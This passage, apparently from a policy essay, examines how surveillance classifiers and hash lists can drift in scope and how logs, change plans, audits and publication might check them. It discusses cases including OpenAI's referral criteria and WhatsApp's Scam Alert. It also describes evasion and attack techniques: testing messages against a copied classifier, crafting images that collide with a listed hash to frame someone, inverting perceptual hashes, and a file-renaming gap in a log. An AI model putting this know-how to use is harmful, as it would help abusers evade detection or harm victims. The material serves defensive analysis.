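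Britain's data protection regulator had no part in the decision. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (Information Commissioner's Office, 5 December 2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Police chiefs had known for more than a year. A hash of the software would not have alerted the regulator either, because the threshold is an operator setting.

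### Longer lists and edited policies

A hash list has to grow as child-protection bodies find new illegal images, so additions are routine. If the list grows fivefold, so does the upper bound on accidental matches.

An addition to the list can also introduce a new kind of target. Abelson and colleagues argue that only policy decisions keep a scanner for abuse images from searching for other material that interests governments. Moving from still images to voice, text or video would require a software update. A user could notice that update, but not a new kind of target in a blinded list like Apple's.

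Adding two words to a language model's written policy can widen it. Changing "messages that threaten violence" to "messages that threaten or excuse violence" would extend the policy to arguments about wars, revolutions and films.

### A new use for the same flags

An operator can change what happens after a flag without changing the criterion. *When PETs misbehave* (Balsa and Shvartzshnaider, 2023), a paper on the misuse of privacy-enhancing technologies, describes a hypothetical hospital that trains a language model on patient data to help teach its staff, then sells the model to an advertiser. The paper treats the sale as a privacy violation on its face, even though the model is the same. Such a change is scope drift only if the declared scope includes the purpose of the flags, which is a reason to state that purpose in the approval.

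OpenAI has changed what it does with flags from ChatGPT. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the account of a person who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI banned the account after human reviewers looked at it, but did not tell the police because it found no sign of credible and imminent planning. On 26 February 2026, after the attack, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account.

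According to the letter, the work on the criteria took place several months earlier. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, explained the rule publicly and added that the company keeps adjusting its escalation criteria based on what it observes. O'Leary also promised periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds, so what the system flags may change too.

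OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no number of conversations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the new criteria increased referrals. In one case OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. Police there arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son, and held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including referral counts by country.

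### Cameras that learned about seatbelts

Roadside cameras in the Australian state of New South Wales originally detected drivers using mobile phones. On 1 July 2024 the same network began enforcing the seatbelt law, according to the NSW Government's *Cameras to enforce seatbelt law from July 1* (2024). The government called this an enhancement of the existing network but did not say whether it needed anything beyond new software. In the first 21 days, the cameras checked 8.3 million vehicles and drivers received more than 11,400 penalties. The NSW Government's *Seatbelt cameras reveal alarming rate of offences* adds that the cameras detected more seatbelt offences in those three weeks than police had issued fines for in all of 2023.

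The state's parliament had passed a law allowing this the year before, so the new category was an approved extension, not scope drift. Drivers also had about eight weeks' notice of the start date, and anyone caught would find out from the fine. But the case shows how much a new category can yield once cameras are already photographing everyone. Ten transportable units have since begun checking traffic in both directions on single-lane roads, also without new cameras, according to the Parkes Champion-Post's *New camera capability takes effect*.

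### The case for updates

A regulator could prevent most scope drift by forbidding changes, but the classifier would gradually become less accurate. People who trade illegal images learn what the classifier misses, slang changes, and image generators produce material that did not exist when the developers collected the training examples.

A frozen classifier can also start to flag more innocent people. In the threshold example, suppose a popular new photo filter raises the average score of innocent pictures from 0 to 0.5. With the threshold still at 3.1, the share of innocent pictures that the classifier flags rises from about 0.1% to 0.5%. The criterion has not changed, because the classifier would always have flagged those pictures, but people now take more of them.

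Updates can make a classifier more precise. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a classifier for abuse images, including AI-generated ones. In early tests with partners, it flagged 48% fewer images while detecting the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). But in 2025 the British police were using version 5.5 of their face-recognition software when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec, which makes the software, told Biometric Update in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that the upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm to replace the software.

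### Approving changes in advance

American regulators face a similar problem with medical AI. A program that detects tumours in scans can improve with more data, but fully reviewing every update would be slow. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without a new application. The device must be safe and effective without any of those changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a poor product approved by promising to fix it later.

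A predetermined change control plan should have three parts, according to a January 2025 presentation by FDA officials (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*). First, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, all within the device's intended use. Second, it describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and inform users, and fixes in advance the results that a new version must achieve. Third, it assesses the risks of each change alone and of all of them together. The FDA's current guidance of the same name (2025) keeps this structure.

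The presentation gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer speed up detection if accuracy does not fall below a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate therefore needs no new application, but a version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug does, because the plan did not mention dosing.

### A change plan for a surveillance classifier

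A plan for a scanner could let the operator add hashes of newly found abuse images and retrain the classifier on new examples of the same offence. The operator would need fresh approval to scan for a new offence, scan a new kind of data such as voice messages, or send flags to a new recipient such as the police.

The plan should limit the rate of false flags instead of fixing the threshold, because retraining can shift the scores. If a new version scored every input 0.8 higher, an unchanged threshold of 3.1 would flag as many innocent inputs as a threshold of 2.3 did before. The National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different face-recognition algorithms are not directly comparable.

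To check an update, an auditor could run the old and new versions on the same test set and look at the inputs on which they disagree. Suppose each version flags 100 of 100,000 innocent pictures, but only 40 pictures are flagged by both. The false positive rate is 0.1% for each version, so the operator could report no change, but an auditor who looked at the 60 newly flagged pictures might find that most of them showed street protests.

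Each updated version should be compared with the one originally approved. If each were instead compared with the version before it and allowed to raise false flags by 10%, ten updates could bring the rate to about 2.6 times the original. Under American law, a manufacturer seeking clearance for a new medical device by comparing it with an existing one must similarly use the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, before any changes under a plan.

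If developers train on the test set, the results will look better than they should. For this reason, Paulsen and colleagues list keeping test data separate as one part of a plan. A fixed test set also goes out of date, so an auditor would need a second set of recent examples. The auditor would use the fixed set to see what the update had changed and the recent set to see how well the new version worked on current material.

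Some changes would show up in the number of flags. In the threshold example, total flags rise from 1,428 to 11,482, an eightfold increase that a regulator could spot without seeing the model. The plan could require a new audit whenever the number of flags moved outside an agreed range, or when reviewers began rejecting a larger share of them. The British threshold change would have triggered an audit in September 2024 and another when it was reversed. But a retrained model that flagged different people in the same numbers would not trigger an audit.

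A notice period gives others time to object before a change takes effect. The operator could announce publicly, two months ahead, that it will start detecting a new offence. But it could not wait two months to add an abuse image that was already circulating, and if it announced a newly detected code word, abusers would know to stop using it. For urgent changes, the operator could inform the regulator at once and publish a general description later.

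An approval could also expire after, say, two years, so that the operator would have to reapply with new test results. This would catch systems that had changed too little as well as those that had changed too much. For example, the Home Office would have had to explain why it was still using version 5.5.

The medical model fits surveillance poorly in several respects. A biopsy can show whether a highlighted spot was cancer, and the patient and doctor both have reason to find out. When a scanner flags an innocent photograph, the owner may never learn of it, and encryption hides most of the pictures that an auditor would need for a realistic test. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers publish a summary of their planned changes and how they will test those changes. If a scanner's operator did the same, people who trade abuse images might use the summary to avoid detection.

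The incentives differ too. Manufacturers of medical devices have a commercial reason to avoid false alarms, because doctors soon tire of a device that keeps raising them. Police forces, however, objected to the higher face-recognition threshold because it gave them too few leads. The FDA is also independent of the companies whose plans it approves. In Britain, the police chiefs' own council ordered the higher threshold, and complaints from police forces were enough to undo it within about a month.

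## Commitments and public logs that fix which model and list are in use

A regulator can enforce a change plan only if it finds out about changes and knows that every user gets the version it approved. WhatsApp has tried to make both possible in Scam Alert, an optional feature that warns people about messages that look fraudulent. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, described the design on 12 August 2026. Some Android testers could switch it on later that month, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026).

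Scam Alert runs a classifier on the user's phone. It checks the wording of messages from people outside the user's contacts and the structure of the conversation. Meta trained the classifier on conversations that users had reported as scams. If it flags a message, the user sees a warning in the chat that the sender cannot see. The user can block the sender, report the message to WhatsApp, carry on, or mark the chat as trusted, which stops further warnings there. Meta does not see the message unless the user reports it or chooses to share it.

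An overly broad criterion does less damage here than in Apple's photo scanner, because the result goes to the person who received the message. But an operator could use the same system for a classifier that reports to the police.

### From Meta's server to the phone

When Meta has a new version ready, its server computes a SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint, of each file: the model's weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model reads) and what Meta calls "other assets". The server lists the hashes in a manifest, a short document that also gives the version and the time, and then hashes the manifest to produce one string that identifies the whole package. If anyone later changed a single weight, the weights would no longer match the manifest, and correcting the manifest would change the string.

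Meta sends the string to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs it with a key that Meta does not hold, so a Meta employee cannot forge approval for a secret model. But Cloudflare does not vet the model and could not learn from the string what the model flags.

The signed string then goes into a transparency log before any phone receives the model. Meta can add entries to the log but cannot change or remove them. If it made a special model for one journalist, it would have to leave a permanent public trace. Cloudflare already audits logs of the encryption keys that messaging services such as WhatsApp use, and its *Key Transparency Auditor* explains that anyone can repeat the checks. But a log entry contains only a fingerprint, so someone watching the log would need the weights to find out what had changed.

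Before a phone loads a model, it makes four checks:

1. It hashes the manifest and verifies Cloudflare's signature, using a public key built into the app. A forged manifest fails here.
2. It looks for the manifest in the log, so a model that Cloudflare signed but nobody recorded also fails.
3. It checks that the log entry is recent enough. Otherwise Meta could bring back an old model with a known fault.
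4. It downloads the files and compares each one's hash with the manifest, which exposes any file that someone swapped on the download server.

If any check fails, the phone does not load the model.

### Who gets which version

The log alone would not stop Meta from publishing two models openly and giving the harsher one to journalists. To prevent this, Meta designed the download so that its server cannot tell who is asking. The phone encrypts its request so that only Meta's server can read it, then sends it through a relay that hides the phone's internet address from the server. The phone also sends an anonymous credential, a token that shows the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without showing which one. Phones make their requests at random times so that Meta cannot easily recognise a user by the timing.

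An operator could also use experiments to bypass the log. Developers normally test a new model on a small group of users first, and an operator that chose the group could put a particular dissident in it. In Scam Alert, the phone picks its own group using a random number it generates. Meta must also log every experimental model. The app rejects groups below a minimum size, and Meta cannot shrink a group or change its properties after publishing them.

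Suppose a million people have turned on Scam Alert and an experimental group takes 1% of them. Any given dissident has a 1% chance of being in the group, and about 10,000 other people will receive the same model. An operator could still give an overly broad model to all 10,000, or to the whole million.

### Counting warnings without seeing them

To measure how often warnings appear and how people respond, Meta has each phone count both and send only the counts, at random times and without a device identifier. A secure enclave merges them with other people's counts, withholds totals that come from too few people, and adds random noise to provide differential privacy. Meta receives only the noisy totals. Before sending anything, the phone checks that the enclave is running software recorded in a public log and that the enclave's privacy settings are within limits built into the app.

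This prevents Meta from learning that a particular person received a warning. The totals could also expose scope drift, since a new version that doubled the number of warnings would stand out. But the totals go to Meta. A regulator could also use them to check for drift if Meta had to publish them for each version.

Meta also uses people's responses to estimate how many warnings are wrong. Someone who marks a chat as trusted after a warning may have recognised a false alarm, or may be a victim who believes the scammer. In the second case the warning was right, and counting it as wrong makes the estimate misleading.

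### The user's record and the outside reviewers

Users can turn on a record of what the classifier did on their own phone. It includes whether the model flagged a message, whether a warning appeared, and which version of the model was running, so it would reveal a model that flagged messages without showing a warning. Meta is inconsistent about which messages the record covers, referring to those the model "scanned" in one place and those it "flagged" in another. If it covers only flagged messages, users cannot use it to check whether the classifier has examined chats it should have left alone, such as those with their contacts.

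The record and the four checks before loading depend on the WhatsApp app, which Meta writes. A dishonest version of the app could skip the checks or leave entries out of the record. Researchers can reverse-engineer the app to find out, but this is slow. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), an audit of another WhatsApp feature, notes that the app's source code is not public and that verifying its behaviour would take significant analysis.

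Meta also promises to publish the weights so that researchers can confirm the model detects only scams. Elsewhere it says that experienced researchers "receive" the weights through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. These could be very different arrangements, since a company can choose whom it invites to such a programme. In either case, a researcher can hash the weights and compare the result with the log, so Meta cannot show reviewers a harmless model and send users another one.

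Before the beta, Meta gave some researchers an early copy of the app so they could confirm that no messages left the phone. It plans to extend the bug bounty to cases where the model departs from its declared purpose. No independent review of Scam Alert appears to have come out by early December 2026. In November the feature was still in limited testing, and Meta had published no figures for accuracy or false alarms, according to Centrum.cz's *WhatsApp nasazuje umělou inteligenci přímo v telefonu, aby odhalila podvodné zprávy*. The article says it is therefore unclear how well the model works in smaller languages such as Czech.

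### Flaws in a sister system

Meta did commission two audits of the WhatsApp feature that summarises messages in secure enclaves. They are the report by Bakos Lang and colleagues and *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025). The feature uses a similar log, relay and anonymous credentials, so the audits give some idea of how such protections fail. The table lists some of the flaws the auditors found.

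| Flaw | What an insider at Meta could have done | Fixed by the end of the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Phones did not check which log an entry came from | Recorded malicious software in a test log that nobody was watching | Yes |
| Log entries never expired | Brought back an old version with a known security hole | Yes |
| The service started even if the check on its model files failed | Run altered files without users noticing | Yes |
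| Fingerprints of model files left out the file names | Swapped the roles of two files without changing the fingerprint | No |
| Meta supplied the key that phones used to encrypt requests | Given one phone a unique key, and recognised its requests | Yes |

Four of these flaws were in the link between the log and the software that was supposed to depend on it. In the file-name flaw, the system hashed each file and then hashed the list of results, so renaming files did not change the fingerprint. Hess and colleagues give the example of two instruction files, one for summarising long conversations and one for short ones. Someone could rename them so that the system used the instructions for short conversations on long ones. Meta replied that its internal controls made such an attack less feasible while it considered a longer-term solution.

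Both audits also found that the protections depend on other companies. Hess and colleagues report, as an informational finding, that the log relies on one honest central party. If Cloudflare helped Meta, it could in principle show one user a log entry hidden from everyone else. With the relay operator's help, Meta could find out who was asking. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that these companies have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so users are relying on the companies' fear for their reputations. An operator could make collusion harder by requiring signatures from several unrelated organisations, preferably in different countries.

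A log also doesn't guarantee that anybody looks at a model before people start using it. For the summary system, Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay between recording new enclave software and releasing it for inspection. A surveillance classifier could have a stricter rule, with phones rejecting any model logged less than, say, two weeks earlier. Urgent updates would then need an exception.

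### Whether the log covers the threshold

Meta's description of the manifest lists the weights and the tokenizer but not the threshold, which an operator can lower without changing either. If the threshold is among the "other assets", changing it would create a new log entry. If it is part of the app's code, researchers might find it. If the server sends it as a separate setting, the log might not show a change.

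In the audit by Hess and colleagues, the firm Trail of Bits found a comparable gap in the summary system. The enclave loaded some settings after fingerprinting its software. An insider could have used one of those settings to load malicious code without changing the fingerprint. Meta fixed this by restricting what the settings could contain.

Researchers with the weights could estimate Scam Alert's threshold without Meta's help. They could send a test phone a few hundred messages, compute each message's score themselves, and see at what score the warnings begin. If that score changed while the log showed no new version, they would know that the log did not cover the threshold. It would be simpler for the operator to put the threshold in the manifest as a number, which the phone would then use.

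### Certifying a secret hash list

An operator can log a hash list in the same way, but cannot share the list or the abuse images behind it with researchers as freely as Meta can share a scam classifier. A log would have shown whether Apple was sending every iPhone the same blinded table, but not whether one of the entries came from a protest poster rather than an abuse image.

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes three ways for the public to check such a list without seeing it. Outside groups certify that they approve the list. A user can get proof that a particular lawful picture is not on it. Users eventually find out if one of their pictures was a false match.

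Groups that examine the pictures could certify that the pictures are illegal, which a certificate under Apple's protocol would not have shown. If each group has its own staff and sources, a government that wants to add a protest poster to the list has to persuade or deceive all of them.

Apple's protocol gives the easiest example of the proof about a single picture. Its table holds αH(h) for each listed hash h, where α is Apple's secret number. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether its front-page photograph, with hash y, is on the list. Apple could give the newspaper αH(y), with a zero-knowledge proof that it had used the same α as in the published value L = αG. The newspaper would then look up the position assigned to y in the table. If the entry there was not αH(y), the photograph could not produce a match. Apple could not evade this check by blinding the photograph's entry with a different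 secret number, because matching works only with α.

The operator could not provide these proofs for every picture, because abusers would use them to probe the list, but it could provide them for published material such as news photographs, party logos and well-known protest posters. If it provided proofs for 999 of 1,000 press photographs, people would want to know why it refused the last one.

Notifying people of false matches helps those who would never have thought to ask. For example, a father would learn that the scanner had matched his holiday photograph by mistake, and could complain. Delaying the notice gives investigators time to deal with real cases without warning the suspects. But someone still has to decide which matches were false, and an agency that wanted the photograph might not admit that the match was false.

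The three researchers describe their protocols as practical and efficient. In the version of the single-picture proof above, the newspaper would receive one point on the curve and a two-number proof, about 100 bytes in all. It could check the proof with a few curve multiplications. The human work would take much longer: at ten seconds a picture, one person would need about 2,800 hours to examine a list of a million, and each certifying group would have to do this separately.

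### Several child-safety bodies and one list

In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson proposed a related scheme in which several child-safety bodies approve the list and a published commitment lets others check that the approved list is the one in use. Levy and Robinson were then technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent, the intelligence agency GCHQ, but wrote in a personal capacity.

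This would make it hard for any one body, or the government behind it, to add something alone. It would also show if a company was using a different list from the approved one. But a commitment to the whole list doesn't let a newspaper ask about one photograph, and it doesn't alert anyone to a false match. Users would have to trust the bodies' judgement of the pictures, whereas Scheffler and her co-authors give them some ways to test it.

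Both proposals depend on the bodies being independent. If they all copy entries from a shared database, a poster that gets into the database may receive every body's approval without anyone looking at it again. Requiring each body to have found the picture separately would be safer, but the list would be shorter. Suppose one body has 600,000 abuse images, another has 500,000, and they have 200,000 in common. A list of only the shared images would contain 22% of the 900,000 known images.

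### A blocklist that users can audit

*Robust, Privacy-Preserving, Transparent, and Auditable On-Device Blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) considers a different case, in which the user's device checks whether a link, document or picture is on a list of harmful items. Private set intersection lets the device learn the answer without revealing the item to whoever runs the list or receiving the whole list.

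The system uses a Merkle tree to make the list auditable. The operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The root is a commitment to the whole list. To prove that an entry belongs to the list, the operator supplies the one neighbouring hash needed at each level. For a list of about a million entries, that means 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If everyone has the same root, the operator cannot block a document for one person by using an entry that is missing from everyone else's list.

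The operator also signs its entries, so it cannot later deny having listed one. If the device blocks a leaked government report, for example, its owner knows what was blocked and can show a journalist the signed evidence.

Thomas and colleagues use ordinary cryptographic hashes instead of perceptual ones. This practically rules out accidental matches, but it would make the system much less useful against abuse images, because any small edit to an image avoids a match. The researchers present two versions of the protocol, one that saves time and one that saves space. They acknowledge that logging or reporting what the device finds raises privacy and censorship concerns they have not resolved.

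### The same model for everyone

A model that is identical on every phone can still single people out by what they write. Suppose Scam Alert gave high scores to messages asking for donations to one opposition party. Every user would have the same model, the log would show when it arrived, and all the phone's checks would succeed, but "This may be a scam" would still appear under the party's appeals. This could happen without Meta intending it, because campaign volunteers ask strangers for money and say that it is urgent, as do many of the scammers whose messages Meta used for training. The users' records would show the warnings, but somebody would have to compare appeals from different parties to notice the pattern.

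Certifying the pictures behind a hash list is not enough if the hashing model was trained for a second purpose, like the models that Jain and colleagues trained to recognise a chosen person.

A proof about a single picture could expose a model designed to detect a politician, because the proof concerns the picture's hash. If the politician's portrait had the same hash as a listed image, the operator could not prove that the portrait was absent from the list. In a system that also counts near matches, the proof would have to cover all the nearby hashes. In either system, someone would have to think to request a proof about that politician.

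The groups should therefore also examine the hashing model and sign one manifest that contains both the model and the list. If the operator changes the model, the groups' approval should lapse even if the pictures stay the same, because the new model gives every picture a new hash and may match different photographs.

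## Publishing or withholding weights and hash lists

A public log can show that everyone has the same model, but outsiders need to be able to run the model to find out what it flags. The operator can decide separately whether to publish each part of the system. It might publish a classifier's weights but not its threshold, or a hashing algorithm but not the list of hashes, and each published part helps different people.

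### What outsiders could do with a copy

If an operator published its photo classifier and threshold, a nurses' union could run the classifier on pictures of wounds, a mosque on pictures of prayer meetings, and a political party on its own posters. Each group could test for what it had most reason to fear without asking permission, whereas a single auditor has to guess what the operator might have hidden. These groups would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to specially altered pictures, but some protester would soon notice if the classifier flagged ordinary photographs of a protest banner. A newspaper could also keep every version, run the old and new ones on its picture archive, and report what only the new one flagged.

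A published model would also help people dispute a flag. A defence lawyer could run the client's photograph through it, find a score of 0.71 against a threshold of 0.70, and cover parts of the picture to see what had raised the score. For a result this close to the threshold, the lawyer would need the operator's exact software and settings as well as the weights. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post about Apple's hashing model, quotes a warning that different devices can compute slightly different hashes for the same picture, because rounding errors build up over the model's 200 or more layers.

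Publishing a threshold lets outsiders check the operator's arithmetic. Apple (2021) planned to publish its threshold, the number of matches an account needed before Apple could open any of them, and expected to set it at 30. Its tests on 100 million innocent photographs had produced three false matches. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, and chose a threshold that gave any one account less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching it by mistake. If false matches are independent, an account would need about 5.8 million photographs to have a one-in-a-trillion chance. But if the rate for family photographs were one in 1,000, an account with 30,000 of them would have 30 false matches on average. Outsiders could do these calculations, but they could not repeat Apple's test without the secret list.

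### What evaders could do with a copy

The main argument for withholding a model is that people can test content against a published copy until it passes. Suppose a scam classifier catches nine in ten versions of a message. A scammer without a copy who sends ten versions will have about nine flagged, and may lose the account after the first flag. With a copy, the scammer can test versions privately, find one that passes after ten attempts on average, and send only that one. The 90% detection rate would then be a poor measure of how well the classifier works against scammers who test their messages first.

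Educated Guesswork describes how knowing an image-matching system's hashing algorithm helps people alter a listed picture so that it no longer matches. If they also know a hash on the list, they can more easily make a harmless-looking picture that matches it and send it to someone to get them into trouble. Publishing the list therefore adds a danger that publishing only the algorithm mostly avoids, though according to the blog, some hashes will probably leak anyway.

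Secrecy is less useful when evaders have an easier way to avoid a scanner. Apple's scanner would have checked only photographs being uploaded to iCloud, so anyone could have avoided it by turning off iCloud photo storage. Keeping NeuralHash secret would have done little to stop a careful abuser, and it would have undercut Apple's claim that researchers could verify the system.

Apple intended to keep a second perceptual hash secret. When an account passed the threshold, the server would use this hash to recheck the matches and reject forged ones before any staff looked at them. Secrecy does less harm here because the second hash can only remove flags. If the first stage flags set A and the second would accept set B, the whole system flags A ∩ B, which cannot be broader than A. The second hash could be used secretly to spare an official's friends, but not to flag protest posters that the first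 stage had passed over. Educated Guesswork cautions that the second check works only if the two hashes seldom make the same mistakes, and suggests that Apple publish figures on how much they overlap.

### What a hash reveals about a picture

Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA* used a neural network to turn PhotoDNA hashes into thumbnail-quality pictures with rough faces and body shapes, although Microsoft has said that nobody can recreate an image from its PhotoDNA hash. If operators published their lists of hashes of abuse images, they might therefore expose the victims again.

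People who submit hashes of their own pictures face a similar risk. Take It Down, a service run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, lets people report sexual pictures taken of them before they turned 18. Their device computes a hash with PDQ, a perceptual hashing algorithm developed by Meta, and sends only the hash. Participating platforms look for matching uploads. The service received about 89,000 hashes in 2023. It told users that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash.

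*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) tested that promise. The researchers trained an image generator to reconstruct 1,000 celebrity photographs from their hashes, which took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. The generator then recovered hair colour and length, face shape and some of the background from the hashes of other celebrity photographs. This worked for PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA, with PhotoDNA arguably giving the closest likenesses.

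The researchers measured success by hashing each reconstruction and its original with three perceptual hashes and counting how many bits agreed. Average agreement was 60% for reconstructions from PDQ hashes, 66% for NeuralHash and 74% for PhotoDNA. They treat each matching bit as a recovered feature, which seems generous, since two random bit strings agree on half their bits on average. Measured with PDQ alone, the reconstructions from PDQ hashes scored only 55%.

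*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) gives more reassuring results. Attempts to reconstruct varied photographs from their hashes failed. Reconstruction had some success with faces and handwritten digits, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and nobody could have been recognised from the reconstructed faces. Inversion seems to work best on pictures with a common layout, because the generator can start from a typical face and use the hash to adjust it. Neither study tested intimate pictures, so it is unclear how much the hashes sent to Take It Down would reveal.

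A leaked hash can do harm even if nobody can invert it. A blackmailer who already has the picture can compute its hash, look for it on the list, and learn that the victim has reported it.

Hawkes and colleagues propose private set intersection as the remedy. Users would enter the hashes of their pictures, platforms would enter the hashes of everything they store, and each platform would learn only which hashes appeared in both sets, so the hash of a picture that nobody had uploaded would stay hidden. Ordinary protocols would be slow with billions of stored pictures. The researchers knew of none designed for this case and left building one to future work. In the meantime, they suggest that people report a picture only if they are sure it is online or have serious reason to expect it to be soon. The researchers wrote to the National Center twice in 2023 and received no reply.

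Madden and colleagues suggest flipping some of a hash's bits at random. Flipping 10% of them made the reconstructed faces look quite different from the originals. But if a matching system tolerates a 10% difference between hashes, the flipped bits alone would reach that limit, and a slightly edited copy could go undetected.

### Whether secrecy lasted

Microsoft released PhotoDNA in 2009, has never published the algorithm, and requires users to sign non-disclosure agreements. But according to Hawkes and colleagues, outsiders had found a likely description of it by 2014, and a working copy leaked in 2021. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs matched PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images.

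NeuralHash stayed secret for a much shorter time. In August 2021, the month Apple announced its scanner, a Reddit user found a version of NeuralHash in iOS 14.3, an iPhone operating system already in use, and rebuilt it. Apple said this version was out of date and that it would not use it, according to AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3*. NeuralHash remained on Apple's devices after the company dropped the scanner, and Apple changed the model around the end of 2023 without announcing the change.

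PhotoDNA's secrecy may have hindered evaders for years, but it also discouraged independent testing. Athalye thinks the closed design is probably why so few people had studied it. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* adds that the software's users did most of the evaluations and did not publish them.

As a result, lawmakers had to rely on figures that outsiders could not check. In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was at most one in 50 billion, "based on testing". In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. The report did not explain how the figure was obtained. Farid, Microsoft and the National Center had set the same rate as the required maximum in 2008, before PhotoDNA's release.

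Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that PhotoDNA and NeuralHash both had far higher error rates on photographs of faces than the official figures. Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results. The photographs were of celebrities, so error rates on ordinary photo libraries may differ. The researchers did not need to know how either system worked, so keeping the designs secret could not have hidden the problem from anyone who could run the software. A government that relies on a secret design should assume it will leak, and should pay for independent tests before it does.

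A child-protection tool can also work with a public algorithm. Meta published PDQ in 2019, and Take It Down uses it.

### Phones and servers

A developer can encrypt a classifier's weights, but a phone must decrypt them to run the classifier, so a determined phone owner can copy them. Even someone who cannot work out how the model functions can run it on chosen pictures, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel did with the 2023 version of NeuralHash. They conclude that the design of a scanner that runs on users' devices "cannot be kept secret".

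A phone can still store secret data that it cannot use by itself. For example, phone owners could have copied Apple's blinded hash list without learning the hashes in it.

A company can keep a model's weights on its own server, and secure computation can hide them even from a device that takes part in the calculation. The weights then stay secret until someone breaks in or leaks a copy, which becomes more likely as more organisations receive one. PhotoDNA ran largely on servers, but more than 150 organisations used it.

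Users who can see a scam warning can still learn about the model by sending themselves test messages and noting which ones trigger it. If only the police see the flags, neither evaders nor honest researchers can test the model from outside, so an operator could keep an encrypted crime classifier like Trask's secret for a long time. When the model is on a phone, people can extract the weights without permission, so withholding them mainly means that researchers who wait for permission get them later.

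### Between open and closed

Operators can also give some people access and not others, or release some parts and withhold the rest.

| Arrangement | Who could discover an undeclared criterion | Who would get help avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Anyone who tests for it | Anyone |
| Admit vetted researchers | The researchers admitted | Nobody, unless a researcher leaks the model |
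| Deposit a copy with an auditor | The auditor | Nobody, unless the auditor leaks it |
| Publish each version after a delay | Anyone, but late | Anyone, to the extent that the current version resembles the old one |
| Open algorithm, closed list | Anyone, if it is in the algorithm; only those who see the pictures, if it is in the list | People who want to alter listed pictures |
| Public specification, secret weights | Only people who can run or query the model | People who can reword content to avoid the written rules |

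Vetting of researchers works best when whoever does it has no reason to hide what they might find. Hawkes and colleagues share their inversion code with researchers and organisations only after checking their requests, which is reasonable for a tool that could harm abuse victims. But an operator that chooses who may examine its classifier, as Meta could through its bug bounty programme, can exclude its harshest critics. A regulator or university could choose the researchers instead, under terms that let them publish what the model flags but not the weights.

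Depositing a copy with an auditor suits hash lists, because the auditor can look at every picture. Concentrix (2024), a company that moderates online content, audited the National Center's list in late 2023. Nine moderators compared 538,922 images and videos with the definition of child pornography in US federal law, reviewing each one twice. They confirmed 99.99% and found 59 exceptions, 50 of which did not meet the definition. The others included cartoons and damaged videos. The National Center removed all 59 within five working days.

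A protest poster would probably have stood out in that review, but the moderators worked fast. They spent 40% to 65% of their working week reviewing, for eight weeks. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about four to six seconds per review, and 60% of the items were videos. NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024) reports that Concentrix donated the work, worth $300,000, and used the National Center's own review system. The results may well be right, but an auditor chosen and paid by somebody else would be more convincing. This kind of audit would not work for a classifier's weights.

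Apple's scanner combined an open algorithm with a closed list of image hashes. Apple said it would publish a root hash, a fingerprint of the encrypted list, so that users could compare it with the one on their own device. In a secure room on Apple's campus, an auditor could check that the list contained only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. The auditor would not have seen the original pictures, and Apple did not say who would choose the auditor.

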